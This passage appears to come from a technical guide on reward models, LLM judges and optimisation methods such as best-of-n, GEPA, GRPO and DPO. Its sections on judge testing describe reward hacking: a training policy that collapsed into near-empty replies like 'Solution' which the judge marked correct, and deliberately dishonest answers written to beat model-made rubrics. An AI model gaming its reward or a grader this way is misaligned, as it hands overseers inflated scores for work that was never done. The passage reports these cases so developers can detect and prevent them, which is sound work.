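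Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, investigated which benchmarks predict overoptimisation. They used school mathematics, where the gold score can simply be whether the answer is right. For each of 14 reward models, they ran best-of-n sampling with up to 1,024 draws per problem and plotted how the proxy and gold scores changed as n grew. They define the degree of overoptimisation as

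$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx},$$

where $f$ is the gold curve, $g$ is the proxy curve, $x$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy and $k$ is the end of the measured range. A $\gamma$ of 0 means that the curves coincide. A $\gamma$ of 0.5 means that the area between them is half the area under the gold curve.

Measuring $\gamma$ for one reward model took over 500,000 model runs, so Kim and colleagues compared 16 benchmark designs to find one that would predict $\gamma$ with less computation. The mathematics part of RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, pairs correct solutions written by people with wrong ones from an early version of GPT-4. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens, while solutions that a model wrote step by step averaged 407. A reward model could therefore do well by favouring short solutions.

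| Benchmark design | Share of variation in $\gamma$ explained |
|---|---|
| Human solution against one from early GPT-4 | 3% |
| Three restyled versions of one correct and one wrong solution | 41% |
| Model-written solution against one wrong solution from a random model | 82% |
| Three correct and three wrong solutions from various models | 94% |

These figures are for one of the two policies tested, and the other showed much the same pattern. The lesson for a developer is to collect several good and bad responses per prompt from different models, and to make sure the two groups don't differ in length or style.

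However, the design that best predicts $\gamma$ isn't necessarily the best benchmark. One design explained nearly 90% of the variation in $\gamma$ but 74% of the variation in results after reinforcement learning, for which another design explained over 83%. Kim and colleagues liken this to Goodhart's law. Their $\gamma$ comes from best-of-n sampling, which depends only on the top response being right, whereas reinforcement learning also uses the scores of the other responses. A benchmark tuned to match $\gamma$ might therefore be valid for only one way of optimising. Kim and colleagues recommend using $\gamma$ to check a benchmark but not as the goal when designing one. With only 14 reward models, the gap between 74% and 83% could be chance, but the argument against tuning to $\gamma$ doesn't depend on that gap.

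Averages across categories can also hide weak results in some of them. Gehrmann cites a finding by Frick and colleagues that pessimistic measures of a reward model, which focus on where it does badly, predict how well the resulting policy performs better than average measures do.

### Why two fields built separate tests

Machine translation researchers have compared their metrics every year since 2007, but people who build reward models have made little use of this work. Gehrmann traces the split to reward models' origins in games and robotics. Researchers who applied reward models to summarisation in 2020 compared their preference data with the word-overlap score ROUGE, but not with the newer metrics that compare meaning. The InstructGPT paper cited none of the earlier work on reinforcement learning for text generation. Almost 40% of the citations in later reward-model papers are to other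 papers on reward models and reinforcement learning, and most are to machine-learning venues.

An evaluation metric usually measures one defined quality, and its scores should mean the same thing in every organisation, whereas a reward model must score everything a chatbot might write, including refusals, according to one company's rules.

The separation has led researchers to miss existing tools. The paper introducing a multilingual reward-model benchmark reported that language models struggled with hard translation pairs and concluded that the task needed more sophisticated methods, but it tested no translation metrics. When Gehrmann tried an old one on the same pairs, it beat GPT-4o on translations into German (68% against 61%) and Chinese, but not into English. The dedicated metric that beat the judges on the faithfulness of summaries (a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, against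 0.50 for the best judge) had been trained on data from the same source as the test, so its advantage may come more from relevant labels than from any general strength of metrics. Still, a developer who needs to score translations or summaries should include specialised metrics in the comparison.

### Ranking whole models

A metric that is poor at comparing single responses can still be good at comparing models. Suppose model A's answers are always 2 points better than model B's, and the metric adds random error with a standard deviation of 20 points to every score. It would score A's answer higher in only 53% of pairs. If the scores were averaged over 1,000 prompts, it would rank A first about 99% of the time, because most of the error cancels out.

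A metric used for release decisions only has to rank models correctly, and Meta could check its heart predictor's ranking against live results. Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning choose between responses from the same model to the same prompt, so a metric for these uses must also compare individual responses well.

Averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias. If the metric also gave B's answers 3 extra points, it would tend to rank B first, and more prompts would make this more certain. Judges do favour certain models. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges on criteria that code can check, such as whether a response follows a formatting instruction. The code checks distinguish bias from cases where the judge's own answers really are better. Some judges were over 50% more likely to mark a failed criterion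 as met when they had written the response themselves. On HealthBench, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Using several judges reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

### Length, format and position

Longer answers may well be better, so a correlation between score and length doesn't prove bias. A developer can compare it with the correlation between human ratings and length. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), LLM judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with response length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. People apparently considered more than the number of words when rating verbosity.

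Changing one feature and leaving the content alone is more informative. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that three of five judges, including Llama, preferred responses padded with filler to the shorter versions, while GPT-4o was nearly neutral and Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones. The test also needs pairs in which the longer response is better because the shorter one is cut off. Otherwise, a judge that always chose the shorter response would pass. All five judges chose the complete response in these pairs at least 88% of the time.

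To test for position bias, the developer shows the judge each pair of responses in both orders and counts how often the verdict changes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the bias at up to 10 to 15 percentage points and recommends recording a changed verdict as a tie. But using swapping to correct verdicts is riskier than using it to test for bias. *Judging the Judges* reports that a swapping strategy lowered three judges' accuracy by 6.5 to 11 points on a set of deliberately misleading pairs.

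*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes how to construct examples that target other biases. For authority bias, the researchers add invented citations to wrong answers. For format bias, they add equations and step headings to wrong answers and leave the correct ones as plain text.

No list of biases will be complete. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) shows a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, a bias few developers would think to test for. Developers can find such biases with little effort by reading the highest-scoring responses to a few hundred prompts.

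### Responses with no answer in them

The next check is to submit responses that should get no credit. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, saw the need for this check when a training run collapsed. They were training a policy to answer questions, with Qwen2.5-72B judging, yes or no, whether each response matched a reference answer. The policy began writing responses of fewer than 30 tokens, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept marking them as correct.

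The researchers then tried ten such responses, from a blank space to "Let's solve this problem step by step.", on five sets of questions. They measured the false-positive rate, the share of these responses that a judge marked correct.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
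| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Retrained 7-billion-parameter judge | 0.1% | 2.9% |

For GPT-4o, the rate reached about 35% for a blank space, the worst of the near-empty responses, and 53.6% for "Let's solve this problem step by step." Yet GPT-4o agreed closely with people on ordinary responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, so the first check in the table at the start of this section would not have revealed the problem.

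To build a more resistant judge, Zhao and colleagues took the first sentence of each of 20,000 model-written solutions and labelled these fragments as wrong. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the fragments and 160,000 ordinary examples. None of the ten test responses appeared among the fragments. The new judge had not simply become stricter about everything, since its agreement with people had a kappa of 0.90. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples, though. Qwen2.5-7B had an average false-positive rate of 12.6% before fine-tuning, while an existing judge fine-tuned on the 160,000 examples alone had a rate of 1.1%. The fragments mainly removed the remaining bad cases, where the rate had reached 11.5%.

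Having the judge reason first and take a majority vote was unreliable. It lowered the 72-billion-parameter Qwen's average rate to 50.9% but raised the smaller Qwen's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Showing the judge only the response and the reference answer, without the question, worked very well for mathematics but much less well for general questions.

Newer judges still give credit for work that nobody did. *OmniStepBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes a second model that reviewed suspicious positive scores and found 143 that the evidence did not support, including some for runs that had timed out. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that newer judges were highly accurate, but they tested the judges on real attempts at an answer, so their result doesn't show whether those judges would also credit missing work. Submitting a few hundred blank responses costs very little, so a developer can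 repeat this check with every new judge and prompt.

### Answers written to beat a rubric

Most rubrics will fail a blank response but may still pass a confident falsehood. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) tested rubrics that language models had written for 169 tasks that nobody can honestly complete. One task asks for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, using only a set of documents that give no such figure. The honest response is to explain that the documents don't support a number, but one criterion in Claude Sonnet's rubric gave full credit for "0.0%", on the grounds that no prevention trials existed. Under that rubric, an answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100 and the honest response scored 36.

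For each task, one model wrote a rubric from the question and documents. A second model read the rubric and wrote the highest-scoring answer it could, and a third scored that answer and an honest one. A fourth checked the second model's answer against a list of claims that the documents did and did not support. The researchers counted a rubric as exploited if a dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one.

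On 150 of the tasks, 8% of the rubrics by Claude Opus 5, the best of eleven models, were exploited, compared with 26% of those by GPT-5.4-mini, the worst. On 45 especially difficult tasks, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics that followed the list of supported claims were never exploited on these 45 tasks, which shows that a rubric can handle them, although the checker used the same list. Telling models to reward faithful use of evidence lowered the rates for the three tested, but 22% of the best model's rubrics were still exploited.

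The exact exploitation rate depends heavily on the checker. With the same rubrics, answers and scores, it was 33% when Claude Opus 5 checked the answers, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Rubrics also vary from one attempt to the next. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 difficult tasks, 27 tasks had some rubrics that failed and some that didn't. A developer therefore needs to test the individual rubrics that training will use, as well as the model that writes them.

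### A small amount of optimisation

Zhao and colleagues' judges could agree with people and still accept blank answers because ordinary test sets contain few blank answers. Optimisation makes such rare responses common. Suppose 1% of a model's responses only promise an answer and are worth 0 out of 100, while the other 99% are spread evenly between 40 and 80. Suppose also that a metric ranks the ordinary responses perfectly but gives the empty promises the highest scores. On random pairs it agrees with people 98% of the time, since only 2% of pairs include an empty promise. But best-of-n sampling picks an empty promise whenever the n responses include one.

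| Responses drawn | Chance of picking an empty promise | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 59 |
| 4 | 4% | 69 |
| 16 | 15% | 66 |
| 64 | 47% | 42 |
| 256 | 92% | 6 |

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give the general formula. Let $u$ be a response's rank by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality at that rank. The average quality of the best of $n$ responses is

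$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

Every rank has equal weight with one draw, but with 64 the top 1% of ranks has nearly half the weight, so a fault there can ruin the result while barely affecting average accuracy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) similarly recommends comparing the whole distributions of proxy and gold scores, because comparing only their means can miss differences among the highest-scoring responses.

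The formula also makes the check fairly easy to run, with no training needed. A developer draws, say, 64 responses to each of several hundred prompts, gets a gold score for every response and calculates $V(n)$ for every $n$ up to 64. The metric passes if the curve keeps rising or levels off, and fails if it turns down.

Gui and colleagues applied this to 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 responses per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all involving writing code, the top eighth of responses by score were worse than average. One reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, improved results with two draws, but by 32 draws the share of correct programs had fallen 5.9 percentage points from its peak. Three others made results worse from the second draw on, by up to 17 points. Ordinary ranking accuracy identified the risky combinations almost as well as the new measure did, so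 it remains a useful first screen, though it doesn't show how many draws are safe.

Passing the test shows only that a metric holds up under the amount of optimisation tested. In the example above, a developer who stopped at four draws would have seen quality rise by 10 points and approved the metric. A fault confined to the top 0.1% of responses has little effect until the developer draws about a thousand responses. Reinforcement learning can move a policy further than sampling any practical number of responses can, so developers also need to check the gold score during training.

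## Raising the score by selection, prompt search and training

A developer whose metric has passed these checks can raise a model's score without changing its parameters, by choosing among several responses, steering the choice of each token or rewriting the prompt. Training, which changes the parameters, takes more computation at the start, but the trained model then needs no extra computation for each reply.

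### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling changes the distribution of responses users receive without changing the model's parameters. That distribution's KL divergence from the base policy has a simple formula.

As before, let $u$ be a response's rank by score, so that a response at $u = 0.9$ beats 90% of what the base policy writes. A single draw is equally likely to land at any rank. All n draws land below $u$ with probability $u^n$, so the best of them has density $n u^{n-1}$. Selection therefore makes a response at rank $u$ more likely by a factor of $n u^{n-1}$, and the divergence is the average logarithm of that factor:

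$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \ln n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln u \, du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The last step uses the fact that the remaining integral equals $-1/n$.

| Responses drawn | KL divergence (nats) | Highest possible win rate against a single draw |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

The win rate is the chance that the selected response, the highest-scoring of $n$ draws, outscores one fresh draw on the proxy metric. Each of the $n+1$ draws is equally likely to score highest, so the win rate is $n/(n+1)$. A response that wins on the proxy metric is not necessarily better on target quality. Going from 64 draws to 1,000 takes nearly 16 times as much computation and adds only 2.7 nats of KL divergence.

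In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove that the divergence formula, which researchers long treated as exact, is an upper bound. They also prove that it is close to the true value only when the base policy rarely writes the same response twice. In the earlier example of two equally likely replies to a thank-you, selection can at most make the higher-scoring reply certain, a divergence of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.17 nats for 64 draws. On prompts with few plausible answers, researchers who rely on the formula will greatly overestimate how far best-of-n has moved the policy, and their comparisons with reinforcement learning at equal divergence will be biased against best-of-n.

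### Guided decoding

Best-of-n throws away most of the text it generates. According to Beirami and colleagues, generating a response in blocks, and keeping the highest-scoring candidate for each block before continuing, generally gives a similar trade-off between score and divergence with a tenth as many draws.

Guided decoding applies the same idea to single tokens. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) takes the language model's k most probable next tokens and uses a small reward model to score the text so far with each one added. The algorithm then multiplies each candidate's probability by $e^{\beta\rho}$, where $\rho$ is its score, between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the scores affect the choice. It rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, samples a token and repeats the process.

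Suppose a review begins "The film was" and the model gives "awful" a probability of 0.7 and "fine" 0.3. A reward model for positive sentiment scores "awful" 0.1 and "fine" 0.6. With $\beta = 4$, the products are $0.7e^{0.4} = 1.04$ and $0.3e^{2.4} = 3.31$, so after normalising, the probability of "fine" rises from 0.3 to 0.76.

Deng and Raffel used this to make GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, write less toxic text. Their method produced the least toxic text of any they compared, including reinforcement learning, as measured by a toxicity scorer they hadn't used for steering. Stronger steering made the text less fluent. Decoding with a model as small as GPT-2 Large took 3.4 times as much computation as usual, but with a 65-billion-parameter model it took only about 3% more, because the reward model was tiny by comparison.

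The continuations were at most 20 tokens long, and the experiments covered only toxicity and sentiment, which can often be judged from half a sentence. But it may not be clear whether a medical answer gives the right dose until the dose appears, so a score for the unfinished text is only a guess.

### Prompt search

The developer can also change the instructions that accompany every request. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) automate this with a language model that reads transcripts of a system's attempts and rewrites its prompt. They argue that reinforcement learning wastes information by reducing each attempt to a number. For example, a program that doesn't compile scores 0, but the compiler's error message shows what to fix.

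GEPA's loop runs as follows:

1. Divide the example tasks into a feedback set and a selection set, and score the starting prompt on the selection set.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool and run it on a few feedback tasks. Record the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, such as which rubric items failed.
3. Show all of this to a language model, which works out what went wrong and writes a revised prompt.
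4. Run the revised prompt on the same tasks. If the average score improves, add the prompt to the pool and score it on the whole selection set.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

In step 2, GEPA considers every prompt that scores highest on at least one task, drops those that another prompt matches or beats on every task, and favours prompts that lead on many tasks. It does this because a search that always picks the prompt with the best average tends to get stuck refining one approach. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, an open model from Alibaba, GEPA's method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when the search always revised the top prompt.

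Prompt search can produce long, specific prompts. In one system that searched for documents in two steps, the starting prompt for the second search was a one-line request for a query. The optimised prompt included an explanation that the first search usually finds only one of the things mentioned in the question. It also included an example: if the first document has the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

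Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method explained below, on six sets of tasks.

| Qwen3 8B | Average over six sets | Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | Average number of attempts used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 45.2 | 27.3 | – |
| GRPO | 48.9 | 38.0 | 24,000 |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 32.0 | 3,936 |

GRPO did better on AIME, perhaps because instructions can supply a missing search strategy more easily than mathematical skill. The gap is only about two of AIME's 30 problems, though. GEPA also works on models whose parameters the developer can't change. It raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 65.2, and prompts optimised for Qwen3 8B raised it to 62.0 without further optimisation. This suggests the prompts mostly contained useful advice about the tasks rather than tricks that suit one model.

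The loop will raise whatever score the developer supplies. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score, the loop found a prompt padded with trivia about honey and the Nile that cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME from 76% to 10%. Most responses ended with a copy of the final-answer placeholder instead of a number.

Prompt search can also make outputs much less varied. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) ran GEPA on Qwen3-8B playing games of the tic-tac-toe family. In 200 games against a simple opponent, the model produced 96 different sequences of moves under the original prompt and 6 under the optimised one. Near-perfect play, which leaves fewer moves worth making, can't explain the loss, because the optimised player was still much weaker than a program that looks one move ahead. GEPA has no penalty on divergence, and a loss of variety affects its search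 only if the metric measures variety. Losing variety may not matter for search queries, but it would for a chatbot that writes birthday poems.

### The KL-penalised objective

Training usually does include such a penalty. The developer looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build on the known solution to this problem:

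$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The policy $\pi^*$ multiplies each response's base probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's reward and $\beta$ is the penalty weight, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results to sum to 1. Solving the equation for $r$ and substituting it into the objective gives $\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximises the objective.

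Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and $\beta$ is 1.

| Response | Base probability | Score | Base probability × $e^{\text{score}}$ | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.1 | 3 | 2.01 | 0.59 |

The average score rises from 0.6 to 2.0, at a divergence of 0.77 nats. Response B becomes less likely, even though its score was above the original average, because C gains so much probability. C's probability would be only 0.21 with $\beta$ at 3, and 0.93 with $\beta$ at 0.5. As Raheja and Pochhi point out, removing the penalty gives all the probability to the top-scoring response.

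A developer can't apply the formula directly to a real model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could write. The training methods below use samples to approximate the solution.

### One GRPO update

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which requires a second network, typically about as large as the model being trained, to predict the score that a partly written response will get. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which saves memory and computation by replacing that prediction with the average score of a group of responses. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using GRPO to train a general-purpose model.

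The carpet rubric shows how an update works. First, the policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, here the four from the earlier table. Next, the judge scores them, giving 11, 14, 10 and 9 points out of 14. The algorithm then centres the scores by subtracting the group's average, and divides by the standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

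The average is 11 and the standard deviation is 1.87. The result, $A_i$, is the response's advantage.

| Response | Points | Advantage | Advantage if bleach cancels all credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blotting and cold water | 11 | 0 | 0.48 |
| The same, plus professional cleaning | 14 | 1.60 | 1.05 |
| All three, plus bleach | 10 | −0.53 | −1.63 |
| Blotting only | 9 | −1.07 | 0.10 |

Finally, the algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make every token of a response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. It limits ("clips") how much one batch of samples can change a token's probability, and it subtracts a KL penalty. The updated policy then generates new responses, and the process repeats.

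With the plain weighted sum, the update discourages the short, safe answer twice as strongly as the one that recommends bleach. With the veto, it strongly discourages the bleach answer and slightly encourages the short one. A flaw in a rubric therefore affects training even when the bad response doesn't score highest.

Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so if the best answer also contains a needless opening paragraph, the update makes that paragraph more likely too. Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate small differences. If four responses score 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81, the last gets an advantage of 1.73, larger than any in the table, although the difference may only be noise in the judge. If all four tie, the advantages are zero and the scores for that prompt don't change the policy. Lambert notes that developers often draw far more responses per prompt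 for GRPO than for older methods, since the advantage depends only on comparison within the group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per prompt, with a KL penalty weight of 0.04.

Some developers now drop the penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves it out when training a model to solve mathematics problems with tools, using a rule-based checker to mark the answers. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), which trained models to write research plans, got better results without it once training had run for a while. With it, some qualities, such as the plans' level of detail, got worse as training went on. Without the penalty, the solution above no longer describes the model that training moves towards, and the developer has to control drift by other means, such as stopping early.

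### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model or any sampling during training. They start from the solution of the KL-penalised objective and rearrange it to express the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

In the three-response example, the natural logarithm of C's probability rose by 1.77 (a factor of 5.87), and that of A's fell by 1.23. These changes differ by 3.00, which is the gap between the two responses' scores. Anyone who knows the two policies can therefore recover the score gaps.

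The Bradley–Terry model needs only the gap between two responses' scores. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels, and the pairwise logistic loss for reward models becomes a loss for the policy itself:

$$L = -\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Each step of direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred response $y_w$ relative to the rejected one $y_l$, and makes the largest updates for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. DPO matched or beat PPO at sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

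DPO is simpler than reinforcement learning but has its own weaknesses. Its loss depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, so it can fall even while the preferred response becomes less likely, if the rejected one's probability drops by a larger factor. The lost probability then goes to responses that nobody compared. Raheja and Pochhi add that the KL constraint holds only at the optimum, not during training, and that a method restricted to a fixed set of comparisons needs much broader data than one that keeps sampling from the current policy.

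The comparisons can come from a rubric judge instead of people. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes drawing eight responses to each instruction, having the judge score each one twice, and pairing the best with the worst unless their scores are nearly equal. DPO then trains the policy on these pairs.

### Combining several rewards

Developers usually care about more than one quality of an output, and the simplest way to combine several scores is a weighted sum. *SERPO* (2026) takes a weighted sum over rubric criteria, scoring each one by the judge's estimate of the probability that it holds instead of a yes-or-no mark.

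Training InstructGPT on the reward model alone made it worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI added a weighted term to the training objective that rewarded the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text. This greatly reduced the declines without making labellers like the responses any less.

A reward's influence depends on how much it varies as well as on its weight. If responses to a prompt differ by 0.5 in helpfulness and 0.05 in brevity, brevity has almost no influence when the two are weighted equally. One of the methods tested in *MatrixReward* (2026) therefore adjusts each reward according to its spread, relative to its average, across a training batch.

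Alternatively, the developer can set a constraint, maximising one score while requiring another to stay above a limit. In the three-response example, suppose that C contains a false claim and that A and B don't. An accuracy reward of 1 for A and B, with a weight of 1, lowers C's probability from 0.59 to 0.34. With a fixed weight, a developer who wants false claims in at most 5% of responses would have to find the right value by trial and error. With a constraint, the algorithm raises the weight while the policy breaks the limit and lowers it when the policy is well within the limit. In this example, the weight would settle at about 3.3, which gives A a probability of 0.40, B 0.55 and C 0.05.

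A 5% limit on false claims is easier to choose and defend than a weight of 3.3. But the limit applies only to what the accuracy checker flags, so if the checker misses half of all false claims, the true rate can reach 10%.

### How far the outputs have changed

InstructGPT showed in 2022 how much this kind of training could change a model. OpenAI's labellers preferred responses from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. On tasks where the model was supposed to use only the text provided, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had. However, InstructGPT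 did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias.

More recent work gives developers finer control by using rubrics, which let them specify the qualities to improve. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* compared two 4-billion-parameter models, one trained on general criteria alone and the other also trained on criteria written for each research goal. Language-model judges compared the two models' plans for machine-learning research and preferred those from the model with the added criteria 88% of the time on meeting the stated requirements and 85% on soundness, but only 16% on feasibility. A plan that covers every requirement may be harder to carry out.

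Training also changes habits that no one meant to reward. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* counted headings in responses to one set of instructions. The base policy produced 17. With two versions of the same rubric judge, the counts were 20 and 21 after DPO, and 39 and 43 after GRPO. GRPO with a different scorer produced 117. GRPO seems to have increased the number of headings more than DPO did, but the choice of scorer made an even larger difference.

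### Responses the model never samples

Selection and training can only favour responses that the model produces. If a good response has a base probability of 0.01%, best-of-64 will sample it less than 1% of the time. In the KL-penalised solution, a response with a base probability of zero stays at zero whatever its score. GRPO has the same problem in practice, because every advantage is zero when no response in the group earns a reward.

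In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing the starting probability directly. The target was a film quotation about life and a box of chocolates. The reward was 1 if the response contained the exact words and 0 otherwise, with a penalty for length. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned one copy of each model to make the quotation more likely and another to suppress it.

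| Model | Unmodified: before → after | Quotation made likelier: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% → 0.00% | 42.8% → 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.8% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.0% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 8.0% → 92.5% |

All the copies with the quotation suppressed started at 0% and stayed there. The largest model failed when unmodified because it never produced the quotation, but it learned perfectly after fine-tuning had made the quotation common. Qwen2-7B made no progress for about 40 steps, then improved rapidly. Small differences in the starting probability matter so much because they change how often the target appears at all. In a group of 64 responses, a target with a probability of 3.5% appears at least once 90% of the time, one with a probability of 0.3% only 18% of the time, and one with a probability of 0.001% less than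 once in a thousand groups.

No single starting probability is enough for training to work well in every case. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started with a 3.9% chance of answering one AIME problem correctly, slightly higher than Qwen2-7B's chance of producing the quotation, but training on correctness alone raised the 3.9% only to 10%.

Partial credit can overcome this problem. When a judge also rewarded five intermediate steps towards the answer, the same model reached 92%, and it combined the steps into solutions that differed from the one the researchers had supplied. Clay and colleagues argue from this result that reinforcement learning can do more than select from what a model already does. Their reward was unusually good, though, because they designed it for one problem with a known solution. Even with this reward, the copy they had trained away from the correct answer never gave it, although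 it learned many of the intermediate steps.

Partial credit is another proxy metric. In the quotation task, Clay and colleagues rewarded responses for how closely their spelling matched the target, which raised Qwen3-1.7B's success rate from about 0.5% to nearly 50%. But for the copy that already produced the quotation fairly often, this worked less well than the all-or-nothing reward, probably because near misses received almost as much reward as the exact words.

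The base policy can even determine the effect of training on random rewards. Clay and colleagues trained models on 100 mathematics prompts, scoring the responses at random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B got better at mathematics, apparently because it already favoured correct reasoning and training reinforced its most common responses. A version of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, fell from 86% to about 32% on a set of school mathematics problems. If a score rises after training, a developer can therefore repeat the run with random rewards to check how much of the gain came from the metric.

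## Training a model to take quality or style as an input

Selection and reinforcement learning use a score to favour some responses over others. A developer can instead write the score into the model's input, so that whoever runs the model can ask for a particular quality or style. Researchers call this conditioning, or conditional training. It has four steps:

1. Score every piece of training text with a classifier, a reward model or a judge.
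2. Convert each score into a label, such as "high" or "humour: 6", and place it before the text.
3. Train the model on all the text, good and bad, to predict each token from the label and the tokens before it.
4. When the model is in use, place the "high" label before the user's request.

The training is ordinary next-token prediction with a few extra tokens in the input. The basic form requires no sampling from the model and no reward during training.

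### What a label does to the output

Suppose that 20 of every 100 answers to some question in the training data are correct. The scorer labels 90% of the correct answers "high", but also 30% of the wrong ones, so 18 correct answers and 24 wrong ones get that label. A model that has learned the data perfectly will answer correctly 18 times in 42, or 43% of the time, when the label is "high". When the label is "low", it will be right 2 times in 58, or 3% of the time. In general, for a prompt $x$, a response $y$ and a label $c$, Bayes' rule gives

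$$p(y\mid x,c) = p(y\mid x)\,\frac{P(c\mid x,y)}{P(c\mid x)},$$

where $p(y\mid x)$ is how often the response appears in the training data. The wrong answers that got past the scorer are "high" examples like any others, so more training on the same labels can't raise the 43%. The developer needs a better scorer.

Discarding the 58 "low" answers and training on the rest would, in theory, also produce a model that is right 43% of the time. But a conditioned model still learns grammar, facts and vocabulary from the low-scored text, and a user can ask it for output with a label other than the top one.

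The formula also limits how far a label can move the model. $P(c\mid x,y)$ can't exceed 1, so a label that covers the top tenth of responses makes any response at most ten times as likely. The KL divergence from the training data is then at most $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, which is about as far as best-of-26 sampling moves a policy. Reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty has no such limit, so conditioning does less damage than it when the metric is flawed but also improves responses less when the metric is sound.

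### Keeping the low-scored text

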